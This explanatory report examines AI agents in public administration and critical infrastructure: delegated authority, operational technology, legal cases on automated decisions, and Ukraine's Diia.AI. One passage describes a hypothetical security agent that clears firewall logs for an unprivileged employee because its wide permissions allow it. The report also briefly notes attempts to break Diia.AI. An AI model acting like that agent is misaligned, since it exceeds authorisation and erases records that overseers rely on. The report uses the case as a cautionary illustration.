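# AI agents in government services and critical infrastructure: authority over citizens' data and industrial control systems

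## What AI agents do in public bodies and industrial plants

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through software tools, with limited human direction. Governments have started to use agents to deal with the public. *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) describes two examples. Ukraine's Diia.AI carries out state services through a chat window, and Abu Dhabi's TAMM is getting a conversational interface for procedures that involve several agencies. Operators of power, water and transport networks also use AI, mainly to spot faults and advise staff, and sometimes to adjust equipment.

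AI agents raise fewer complications in an ordinary company than in a public body or an industrial plant. Dissatisfied customers can leave a company, but citizens have only one tax authority. A public body also needs a legal basis for what it does to people, while a company may generally do whatever the law does not forbid. At a waterworks or an electricity substation, whoever owns it, some mistakes cannot be reversed, such as flooding a street.

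### Agents, chatbots and older automation

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but most descriptions list the same parts. An agent has a model, standing instructions and often a memory that holds information from earlier exchanges. The model is usually a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. A chatbot may have all of these parts, but an agent can also plan, meaning that the model writes out the steps a task needs, and use tools. A tool is any software the model can call to do something outside itself, such as searching a database, making a payment or controlling a device.

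Suppose a resident asks a council to move her parking permit to a new address. A chatbot replies with the rules and a link to the form, whereas an agent looks up her permit, checks whether the new street is in a permit zone, and finds that the address register still shows her old home. The model receives that result and revises the plan, so the agent asks her for a tenancy agreement, reads it, updates the permit and sends a confirmation. The agent repeats this loop of planning, acting and reading the result until it finishes the task or meets a problem it cannot resolve.

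Computers have changed permits and paid benefits for decades without AI agents. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls this older software "hand-coded" because programmers write every rule in advance. Its examples are the American platforms that determine eligibility for state benefits, such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS. When those platforms went wrong, the cause was usually an incorrectly coded rule, and an auditor could in principle find the faulty line. Programmers don't write an agent's steps in advance, so it may take different steps for two residents who make the same request.

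The typology places three types of system between hand-coded systems and agents. "Glass-box" systems learn their rules from data, but an expert can still read those rules. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. "Black-box" systems also learn from data, but by methods that even experts cannot follow. "General-purpose" systems, mostly language models, usually come from an outside supplier, and the public body adapts them to its work. New York City's MyCity chatbot was one, and it wrongly told business owners that they could take part of their workers' tips.

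The MyCity error did harm only if an employer believed it and acted on it. An agent with the same error and a connection to a payroll system could have made the deduction itself. The word "chatbot" doesn't show which kind of system a government has bought. Estonia's Bürokratt began as a hand-coded chatbot, and its developers are now adding a language model that can query state databases, which makes it the typology's only government example of an agentic system.

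Some systems contain several agents. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for groups of agents that split up a complex job and work on it over long periods. Other bodies also use the term for single agents. The distinction matters for authority because an agent that hands part of its job to another may also hand over some of its access.

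### Ability, permission and legal power

Delegated authority is power to act that a person or body passes to another, here to software, within stated limits. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which advises civil servants, describes an agent as doing tasks "with the delegated authority you grant it". Citizens can delegate as well. In *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems*, a post from the British government's AI Studio, Downs compares agents that act with a user's permission to the charity workers who help people with legal or financial problems.

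It is easy to run together what an agent can do, what the computer system lets it do, and what the law allows.

An agent's technical ability depends on its model and tools, and it can grow without anyone deciding that it should. IMDA gives the example of a "computer use" agent, whose main tool is an ordinary computer with a browser. It can do nearly anything a person could do on that computer, without engineers having to build a separate connection to each system.

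Permission is a software setting that determines which tools an agent may call, which records it may open, and whether it may change them or only read them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats permission as a matter of security engineering. Organisations often set permissions too wide. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with the cybersecurity agencies of four allied countries, gives the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only one person's. It also describes an imagined agent that installs security updates and has broad rights to change files. An employee with no special privileges asks it to install an update and clear the firewall's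 logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though nobody had decided that this employee could clear the logs.

Legal power is separate from ability and permission, and no system setting can create it. If a benefits office gives an agent a copy of a caseworker's login, the agent has the ability and permission to stop a family's payments. Whether that stop is a valid decision depends on the statute that says who decides and how. Conversely, a minister may have full legal power to automate a decision while the agent still has read-only access to the database. In a private company, the managers who set the agent's permissions can usually also authorise its actions, but in a public body these responsibilities may belong to different people. The IT department may then grant access before anyone has asked the lawyers whether the agent can lawfully make the decision.

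Responsibility for an agent's work is less settled. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a series of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. This definition fits a handover between two officials well but fits software badly, because agents have no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect, as the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) points out. A department can give an agent a task and the access to do it, but it cannot pass on the duty to answer for the result, because the agent has no way to fulfil that duty.

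### Operational technology

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes in sectors such as power, water and transport. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) divides a typical system into a few components, and a water pumping station is an example of how they work together.

In a hypothetical water system, a station pumps water to a tank on a hill above a town. A sensor in the tank measures the water level. A controller, a small rugged computer at the station, compares that reading with a target called the set point, say three metres. It starts the pump when the level falls below the target and stops it when the tank has filled. The pump motor is an actuator, the general name for a part that moves something in the physical world. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop because the result of each command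 feeds back into the next. The system would be an open loop if the pump ran from midnight to five every night regardless of the water level, and it would be in manual mode if someone switched the pump on by hand.

Miles away, an operator watches a supervisory screen. The SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system behind it collects readings from many stations at fixed intervals, perhaps every five seconds or every minute. It displays levels, flows and alarms, and can send a new set point back to a station. The operator chooses the targets and steps in when something looks wrong, but does not run the pump from moment to moment.

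This division of labour determines where human approval is practical. Control loops repeat at intervals that range from milliseconds to minutes, and NIST notes that people may be unable to keep up with the faster ones. A person can't approve every command to a motor but can approve a change of set point. That change may be a single number, but a value that is too high can overflow the tank, and one that is too low can leave the town short of water for a fire. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum background* lists rollback controls, which undo what an agent has done, among the things agents require. A rollback can correct a wrong entry in a permit database, but at the pumping station it restores only the earlier set point and can't return water that has already moved.

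Most AI systems in plants today are not agents. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with other American agencies and agencies from six other countries, describes predictive models that learn normal readings and flag odd ones. Language models and agents typically run further from the equipment, in the business network at the top of the Purdue model, which divides an industrial network into layers. CISA and its partners distinguish between passive systems, whose recommendations go through the plant's normal procedure for making changes, and active systems, which influence control directly. They advise caution with the latter because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

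### A ladder of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. On this view, designers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action, while a simple program that does sums in the background all day has a lot. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of tools an agent has, so a public body can restrict either one without restricting the other.

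Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. For public decisions and physical plant, it helps to classify agents instead by what happens to their output, since rights and water levels change only when that output takes effect. The scale below does this. Its tasks are illustrative, and the plant examples use the pumping station.

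| Rung | What happens | Public-service task | Plant task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | The agent replies and changes nothing | Tells a parent which documents a childcare claim needs | Tells an engineer how often a pump failed last month |
| Drafts | A person edits, uses or discards the text | Writes a letter asking for a missing payslip | Writes a work order for a worn bearing |
| Recommends | A person makes the choice | Suggests to a caseworker that a claim meets the conditions | Suggests a date to take a pump out of service |
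| Acts after approval | The agent carries out a step once a person agrees | Renews a parking permit when an official confirms | Sends a new set point when the operator confirms |
| Acts and reports | The agent acts and leaves a record for later review | Issues a copy of a certificate already on the register | Moves pumping to cheaper hours within fixed tank limits |

The fourth rung, where a human approves the agent's actions, covers several arrangements. IMDA, which adapted the work of Feng and his colleagues into four degrees of human involvement, distinguishes three of them. The person may approve every step, approve only the significant steps, or approve only when the agent asks at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount. In the third arrangement, the agent may do a great deal before anyone sees it.

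A higher rung doesn't always mean more danger, either. An agent that issues copies of existing certificates sits at the top, but its mistakes are mostly easy to correct. An agent that recommends refusing disability benefit sits two rungs lower and could do far more harm if busy caseworkers tend to accept its recommendations. IMDA therefore considers the scope of an agent's actions and whether anyone can reverse them, as well as its autonomy, when assessing risk. The ladder also leaves out who starts the process, which Parazzoli and Monge treat separately. An agent that starts a permit renewal based on the expiry date provides a different service from one that waits for the resident to ask, even if an official approves both in the same way.

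The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners currently recommend that organisations use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give it broad or unrestricted access. Several of the uses that governments have in mind, including claims and enforcement, are hard to describe as low-risk. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) expects agents to bring real value to government, but also says that their capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

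### What the research on AI in government has studied

Much of the academic work on AI in the public sector is hard to use for judging how well such arrangements perform. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 papers about AI, drawn from the most-cited papers of each year from 2019 to 2025 in leading journals of public administration and digital government. They found that 50 of them (55%) give too little detail to tell which of the five types of system they are about. They also found that 31% of the papers justify their work with one type of system and then study another, in a way that affects the argument, and that 41% draw at least one conclusion broader than the system they studied can support.

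A paper was marked as mismatched or overgeneralised if it contained a single faulty claim, which raises those two figures. The checking had the opposite effect, because a second reader could remove marks but not add them, and removed 20 of 148. Rystrøm and colleagues did not measure how often two readers working separately would agree, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the general pattern. The papers they counted were imprecise, but not necessarily wrong.

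The imprecision is still harmful, because what a finding means depends on the type of system. A study might report that people accept decisions by "AI" once they have had an explanation. If the system was hand-coded, the explanation could be the actual rule. If it was a black box, the explanation was an approximation produced afterwards, and if it was a language model, the explanation may have been fluent text with no reliable connection to how the system produced its output. A ministry needs to know which type of system was studied before it applies the result. The type of system also matters for the common advice that a public body needs large amounts of good data of its own before it can use AI, which is true if it trains the model itself but largely irrelevant if it buys one.

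None of the 91 papers studied an agentic system, partly because agents of the current kind began to appear only in 2023 and recent papers have had less time to collect citations. The field's best-known findings on human oversight therefore come from other settings, typically ones where an official looks at one score or answer and decides what to do with it. An official who supervises an agent may first see a case after the agent has searched four databases, written to two of them and sent the citizen a letter.

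## The legal power to let software act for the state

A bank may let an AI agent write off small debts unless some law forbids it, but a tax office can waive a debt only if a statute gives it the power. The rule is stricter for the tax office because a public authority can tax people or cancel their licences without their consent, while a company mostly changes people's rights through contracts they have agreed to. Courts therefore check that the law gave this body, and this person within it, the power to act.

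A public body needs this power to let software make administrative decisions, which are acts that change or determine someone's legal rights or duties. Much of an agent's work, such as summarising a file or drafting a letter, involves no such decision and needs no special statute, although data protection law still applies. The difficulty begins when the agent's output itself stops a payment or cancels a debt.

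### From the statute to the software

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, shows how a legal power passes from a statute to the official who uses it. The statute allows the Commissioner of Taxation to cancel interest on late tax. The Commissioner cannot read every request and so delegated the power to a Deputy Commissioner. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, had authority to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. He typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter to the taxpayer. A legal rule supported each step from the statute to Celantano, but no rule passed the power on to the computer.

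British ministers can often act through officials without formally delegating their powers. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory, partly because an official had made the order instead of the minister. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge, reasoning that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, so responsible officials normally carry them out. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions and god-like technology* that the official is legally the minister's "alter ego" rather than a delegate, and the official's decision is the minister's own.

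Later cases set limits on the Carltona principle. In *Oladehinde*, which concerned deportation decisions that immigration officials took for the Home Secretary, Lord Griffiths required "a person of suitable seniority" for whom the Home Secretary accepts responsibility. In *R v Adams* (2020), the Supreme Court held that only the Secretary of State could approve the order that interned Gerry Adams in 1973. Lord Kerr also took the provisional view that courts should consider the statute's wording and the seriousness of the consequences, rather than presume that officials may act. Illingworth, writing in 2020, doubts that a minister could pass a decision to a machine without first making sure that its decisions are fair and explainable.

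Sales (2025), a Supreme Court justice, raised the same doubt in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, warning that nobody can assume that the Carltona principle covers an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person covers delegation to software. The second warning matters to English councils because the Local Government Act 1972 lets them delegate functions to committees and officers, and an AI agent is neither. The lecture is not binding on courts, but it indicates how a senior judge would approach the question. Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines* (2026) treats whether AI will take over decisions as ultimately a political question. On Sales's account it is also a legal question, and officials should ask the legal question first.

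### Whether a computer's letter is a decision

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, made up of $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 Pintarich received the letter that Celantano had generated. It offered to accept $839,115.43 by the end of January and described this as a payout figure that included interest. He showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him it had sent the letter in error, and it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

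Celantano testified that he had not read the letter before it went out and had made no decision about the interest. He believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. All three judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but he lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Nobody at the tax office had reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on.

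Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have asked whether Celantano was following the agency's normal practice and whether people outside the agency would see the letter as a decision. Otherwise, he argued, an agency could disown its letters by pointing to what an officer had been thinking. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted it because agencies increasingly combine human and automated work. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to include decisions made without human thought.

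AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) notes that the majority took its test from an earlier migration case. In that case a tribunal member had made up his mind, and the only dispute was whether he had done enough to make the decision final. The software in *Pintarich* was only a letter template, so the court did not have to rule on a system built to make decisions. But under the majority's reasoning, if an agent grants a request that no official has considered, the citizen may have nothing to rely on, and if it refuses one, there may be no decision to challenge. By contrast, a court reading a letter from a bank would ordinarily ask what a reasonable reader would take it to mean, whatever the bank's staff had been thinking.

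### Statutes that attribute a computer's decision to an official

Parliaments can solve this problem by legislation. A statute can authorise a computer program to make certain decisions and treat each one as the decision of a particular office-holder, even if nobody thought about the case. Lawyers call this deeming. Kerr's example was section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a program's decision as the agency's own.

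In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's decisions on benefits, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts Australia's federal bills, advises departments on when they need a deeming provision. Under OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), any system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. The provision must also nominate, by title, a natural person with ultimate responsibility, usually the minister or the head of the department. OPC also allows a body with its own legal personality to fill the role, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement for a natural person. Deeming gives the citizen someone to hold responsible but adds no human consideration of the case, which the nominated person will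 probably never see.

OPC is more cautious about decisions that need judgement, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person to hold a licence or has made reasonable efforts. Departments should take advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a provision that automates such decisions. Senate committees then examine whether the system would "fetter" a discretion by applying fixed criteria to cases that someone ought to decide on their individual merits.

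Australia tested that caution in 2026 with a bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. The bill put before parliament explicitly allowed the automation of decisions involving discretion, an evaluative judgement or a state of mind, according to Barlow in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making*. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that the bill passed in August amid denials about automation. The final wording of the Act determines how far the scheme may now automate such judgements.

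General rules are taking longer. According to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), the Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on a common framework for automated decisions in November 2024. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing one, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On 7 September an independent MP, Kate Chaney, introduced her own bill for a mandatory framework, as the royal commission on the unlawful Robodebt scheme had recommended in 2023. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* lists the bill's main elements as transparency, human oversight and rights of review, and reports that the government had still not committed to such safeguards.

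### Germany's exclusion of discretion

German law limits full automation by the type of decision. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, a provision dating from 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation" (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). An official has discretion when the law leaves a choice between several lawful outcomes, typically by using the word "may". A margin of appreciation is room to judge whether someone meets a broad standard, such as the quality of an exam answer, and courts only partly review that judgement.

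Because a legal provision is required, lawmakers rather than the agency choose which procedures are suitable for automation. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) finds few examples so far, mainly broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. It also shows that the absence of discretion is an imperfect test of what software can handle. A statute may leave the official no choice of outcome but still depend on a phrase such as "prevailing public interest", which is hard to put into code. Conversely, automation may be allowed where an official has discretion on paper but only one outcome would be lawful in the circumstances.

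The separate codes for tax and social benefits are worded more loosely. Both permit full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, though the tax code permits it only for assessing tax. Taxpayers can ask for an official's attention in a special section of the tax return. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 omits the ban on discretion. It requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to offer advice and hearings in non-digital form.

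A decision that breaches section 35a is usually unlawful, but not automatically void. Most scholars treat the breach as an error of form, which a court may disregard in some circumstances. The authority cannot repair the decision afterwards, and would have to start new proceedings to replace it with one made by a person. If the case called for discretion, the breach is more serious and the decision may be void.

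Section 35a suits the software German authorities mainly use, which gives the same result every time and follows steps an auditor can trace. An AI agent built on a language model has neither property. Parliament could still authorise one for a simple decision without breaching the section, because the wording covers every kind of automatic means.

### When advice counts as a decision

Most of these rules apply only if the software makes the decision, so an authority can try to avoid them by having an official approve the software's proposals. Data protection law limits this workaround. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and national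 or EU laws that authorise it with suitable safeguards. A public body would normally need the last of these.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered what "solely" means in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA calculated the scores and banks decided on the loans, so SCHUFA could argue that it made no decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score largely determines whether the bank refuses credit. As Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report, one commentator objects that this replaces a fairly clear question, whether a human took part, with a vaguer one about how much influence the software had. Claimants may find that influence hard to prove. The older test is easier to apply, but an authority could meet it by having someone approve the software's output without reviewing it.

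The United Kingdom has loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone in most cases. They must tell the people affected, let them put their side and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

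The 2025 Act regulates how organisations of all kinds use personal data, but it leaves open whether a minister's powers extend to software. A private lender can treat the new articles as permission to automate decisions, but a government department must also find a statute or principle that lets it do so. Mondaq's *AI and public law* (2025) notes that at the end of 2025 the British state had no specific legal framework for automated decisions.

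From 10 December 2026, Australia's federal privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when a program makes or "substantially shapes" decisions that significantly affect people, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Much like the SCHUFA ruling, the requirement covers software that influences decisions without making them, but it creates only a duty to disclose.

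### A ten-second approval

Suppose that a public body has overpaid a woman's training grant by 3,000 and wants the money back. Under the statute, it "may" waive the debt if repayment would cause hardship. An AI agent gathers her bank statements, rent agreement and a doctor's letter, weighs the hardship and proposes a waiver. An official opens the proposal and approves it ten seconds later, which is long enough to read about 40 words at an ordinary speed. Legal systems differ in how they treat the features of this case.

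An Australian deeming statute that covered discretionary waivers would give the waiver a firmer legal basis than the other approaches described here. The law would treat the agent's decision as the department head's, so the waiver would not depend on what the official did in those ten seconds. The woman could still challenge a refusal as unfair or irrational, since OPC expects automated systems to meet the ordinary principles of administrative law.

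Without a deeming statute, the waiver would probably still count as a decision in Australia. In *Pintarich*, Celantano never considered cancelling the interest, whereas this official knew that a waiver was on the screen and agreed to it, which is a mental process, though a minimal one. If the official had approved a batch of 50 proposals without noticing what was in them, the authority could use the reasoning in *Pintarich* to argue for reclaiming the money. Even where a decision exists, a court can set it aside if the official ignored something relevant.

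In the United Kingdom, the Carltona principle would not prevent this if it happened in a minister's department, because a human official gave the approval. But the official may only have rubber-stamped the decision. Sales suggests that an arrangement with human approval could be lawful if the human can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the outcome, and has considered all the relevant data. Nobody can consider bank statements, a rent agreement and a doctor's letter in ten seconds, so the approval would probably be unlawful. It might also fail the 2025 Act's test of meaningful involvement, in which case the tighter rules on health data would apply because of the doctor's letter.

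In Germany, section 35a would forbid the agent from granting this waiver alone, because the word "may" gives the authority discretion. The official's click makes the procedure only partly automated, and German law places few limits on software that assists officials. Section 35a would therefore not apply, but the decision could still be challenged, because an official who adopts a proposal without thought has not exercised the discretion that the statute requires. The official would need to be able to show that they had given some thought to the woman's own circumstances.

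Because of the SCHUFA ruling, a court in Germany or elsewhere in the EU could also treat the agent's proposal itself as the automated decision if officials nearly always follow it. The proposal would then need a law that authorises it and provides safeguards. This would extend the ruling, because SCHUFA and the banks were separate organisations, whereas here one authority runs the agent and employs the official.

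The woman is unlikely to sue over a waiver in her favour. A dispute would arise if the authority changed its mind, as the Australian tax office did, or if the agent proposed a refusal and the official approved it just as quickly. The time the official spent would then matter as evidence. A caseworker who spends ten seconds on a paper file usually leaves no trace of that, but a computer system can record when the official opened the proposal, which documents they viewed and when they approved it.

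### Limits borrowed from administrative law

None of these rules tells a government which tasks it should hand to software if it can get the power to do so. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) looks for an answer in the way American law controls government agencies. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, for example to set the thresholds at which a company must test its models for danger, but its argument also applies to decisions about benefits and debts. Legislatures give power to agencies that know more than legislators do and may drift from their original purpose, and a public body that relies on a capable AI agent faces the same two problems.

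Caputo proposes to borrow several limits from the law on delegation to agencies. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle", so a delegation to AI should likewise have a specific and limited purpose. Courts also expect Congress to be extremely explicit when it delegates questions of major importance, and Caputo suggests that people should keep some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, for themselves or supervise them closely. Procedure can make up for some lack of expertise. A judge who cannot tell whether an agency's technical conclusion is correct can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a justification invented later. People affected by a decision should also have a chance to take part, because they often know things that the decision-maker does not.

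In the debt example, a specific purpose might be to identify hardship in overpayment cases below a fixed sum, with no power to begin recovery. The authority might reserve refusals for officials, on the ground that a wrong refusal does more harm to a person in hardship than a wrong waiver does to public funds. These limits are easy to write into an agent's permissions, and an auditor can check them.

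The main objection is that software, unlike an agency, cannot answer for what it does. A legislature can question an agency's head, cut its budget or abolish it, and a court can order it to decide again. These controls depend partly on the threat of consequences, so they are much weaker when the delegate is software. Caputo accepts that administrative law doesn't fit the problems of AI in many areas, and presents the paper as a preliminary sketch. The Supreme Court has also been reconsidering some of the basic doctrines of American administrative law.

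The objection is a good reason not to treat an agent as a small agency with responsibilities of its own. It is a weaker argument against the limits themselves, because a limit on purpose or a list of reserved matters binds the public body that delegates, and that body can answer in court. The duty to give reasons is harder to apply to an agent. A court can test an official's reasons against the record and hold the official to them, but a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its output. Caputo hopes that techniques for inspecting a model's internal workings will eventually reveal more about its reasons than anyone can learn about a human official's. Until they do, it is safer for courts to follow Sales's advice and examine after-the-fact reasons with care, especially when the responsible official cannot explain why the system reached its result.

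## How a citizen's request becomes an official act

Even when an agent has legal authority, some system has to establish a citizen's identity, work out what she wants, find the right record and issue a document that a bank or court will accept. Ukraine's Diia.AI divides these steps between a language model and ordinary software.

Diia is the Ukrainian government's app and web portal for public services, with about 23 million users. In September 2025 the Ministry of Digital Transformation added Diia.AI to the portal.

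### One request through Diia.AI

Suppose a woman in Lviv needs proof of income to rent a flat. She logs in to the portal, agrees to use the assistant and types "I need an income certificate". The certificate then arrives in her account and by email. Digital State UA's *Diia.AI*, an article prepared by the GovTech Alliance of Ukraine, describes the steps between her request and its delivery. The table combines that description with the ministry's.

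| Step | What performs it | What the published accounts leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Login and consent | Diia's own login | What exactly the user consents to |
| Removing personal details | Filtering software inside Diia | How often it misses something |
| Reading the request | Gemini, Google's language model | How often it misreads one |
| Choosing the service | Gemini, from a fixed list | Whether anything checks the choice |
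| Querying the register | Fixed code in Diia | What happens if records are missing or conflict |
| Producing the certificate | Fixed code in Diia | How often a certificate is wrong |
| Delivery | Fixed code in Diia | What happens if delivery fails |
| Logging | Not stated | What Diia keeps, for how long, and who can read it |

Gemini receives descriptions of the available services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of describing software tools to a model. Each description lists the details the service needs and the result it returns. Gemini matches the woman's message to one of these services and requests it. A "service layer" built by the contractor Kitsoft then carries out the steps on the same platform that already ran the portal.

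The model can therefore order a certificate but cannot write one. *More than 380 thousand citizens received income certificates through the Diia* (State Tax Service of Ukraine, 2025) explains that the portal's certificates take their figures from a state register and carry the tax service's electronic seal, an institution's equivalent of a signature. That description is older than Diia.AI, but ordering through the chat presumably produces the same document. A landlord can trust the certificate because of the seal, which Gemini has no part in applying.

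This design limits the damage a model error can do. Gemini might order the wrong document, but it cannot introduce an error into the income a certificate states. The assistant's own messages lack this protection. Fedorov wrote in *Diia.AI*, an article from his time as digital minister, that the assistant may answer identical questions differently because it composes each reply afresh. Only the sealed certificate is an official act, even when a generated explanation appears in the same chat.

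The published accounts disagree about how Diia hides personal data from Gemini. Digital State UA reports that the data is removed completely, so the model receives only the substance of a request, such as "the user wants to open a business". Apolitical, a network for public servants, reports that neutral placeholders replace the data and a government system later restores the real details. In dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*, Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting digital minister, says that intermediary software encodes the data and decodes the reply. Placeholders would be more useful than removal when a request involves several people, because the model could still tell the people apart.

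Any such filter has trouble with free text. A user who writes that she is the widow of her village's last mayor has identified herself without giving a name or number. The ministry asks people not to type card numbers, passport numbers or medical diagnoses into the chat, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has explained how to obtain certificates*. The protection therefore depends partly on what users choose to write.

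Logging matters most when someone disputes a result. An investigator would need to know what the woman typed, which service Gemini chose and what the register returned. *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, says the model does not store user data. This helps privacy, but it means only Diia could hold a complete record.

### From certificates to fines

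Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched the agent in the mobile app on 14 May 2026 as an open beta, a public test version. The ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) lists three services at launch: residence certificates for adults, residence certificates for children, and payment of traffic fines. For a residence certificate, the app asks whom the document is for, and a parent can select one or more children.

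With fines, the agent starts the process by sending the driver a message with the date and amount. The driver checks the details and presses a button to pay, and a receipt appears in the chat. Komersant Ukrainian reports that when the car is registered to someone else, the driver can also accept responsibility or appeal in the chat. On the ladder of autonomy, paying a fine is an act after approval, while issuing a certificate is closer to the top rung, where the agent acts and reports.

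By September 2026 the agent could also fetch a credit report. 24 Канал's *От цифрового к агентивному государству* (2026), a column by Ukraine's chief AI officer, Roman Kyslyi, describes the steps. The agent checks whether the user is still entitled to a free report that year, takes the verified taxpayer number from Diia, sends the request to the Ukrainian Bureau of Credit Histories and returns a PDF in the chat. If the user has already had that year's report, the agent gives the date when the next one is due.

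None of these services requires the agent to make a judgement. A certificate repeats what a register already contains, and the driver decides whether to pay. The legal problems of automated discretion have therefore hardly arisen, although Ukraine has started to make rules on related uses of AI. In June 2026 the Cabinet adopted a resolution that officially allows AI in the software of the country's administrative service centres, according to dev.ua's *Artificial intelligence will speed up the work of ASCs*. The ministry's announcement of the mobile agent cites no similar resolution.

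The next steps may reduce the user's role. RBC-Ukraine's *Епоха AI-агентів*, another column by Kyslyi, announced voice input on the portal in August 2026 and links to a news story whose headline raises the prospect of Diia's AI paying fines by itself. If the agent paid without asking, a driver with good grounds to contest a fine might find out only after the money was gone.

### Many users, few published results

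On its first day on the portal, Diia.AI had 4,364 users and produced 425 income certificates, 23% of all those ordered that day, according to dev.ua. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026) reports that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used it and it had delivered over 6,000 certificates. That is about three certificates for every hundred users, so most people evidently came to ask questions or try it out.

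The app drew far more users than the portal. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) gives the ministry's figure of 3 million users in the app's first month, and reports 350,000 users and 2 million messages on the portal by June. Bornyakov was quoted in May as saying that the portal's agent had issued more than 350,000 certificates. The number of certificates would have had to rise more than fiftyfold in two months, so the figure is more likely a count of users.

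The ministry has not published the agent's error rate. RazomUA's *Million in a Week* (2026) criticised it in May for this and for not publishing a way to appeal against what the agent does. Apolitical reports satisfaction scores above 80% from the early rollout, but these are a poor measure of accuracy, because someone who receives a prompt, confident and wrong answer may rate it highly and learn of the mistake weeks later.

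The developers have acknowledged problems in general terms. In the talk *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, Ovcharenko, the ministry's technical chief for AI, names old state registers and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces as fluently as true ones. The team responded with retrieval, in which software first finds relevant passages and gives them to the model to work from. Bornyakov said that a very large part of the portal's traffic came from people trying to break the agent, and that the team had to add another layer of protection. He did not say whether any of these attempts succeeded.

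News reports often print Diia.AI's numbers beside the much better-known numbers of a separate support bot. Babel's *More than half of the requests in "Diia" are already processed* describes this bot as a ChatGPT-based tool that answers questions through Telegram, Viber and Facebook Messenger. It handled 52% of requests without a human operator in its first month, in 2025. By February 2026 the share was over 90%, across more than 165 services, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026). These percentages do not measure how many answers were right, and they do not cover certificates or fines.

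### Britain, Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

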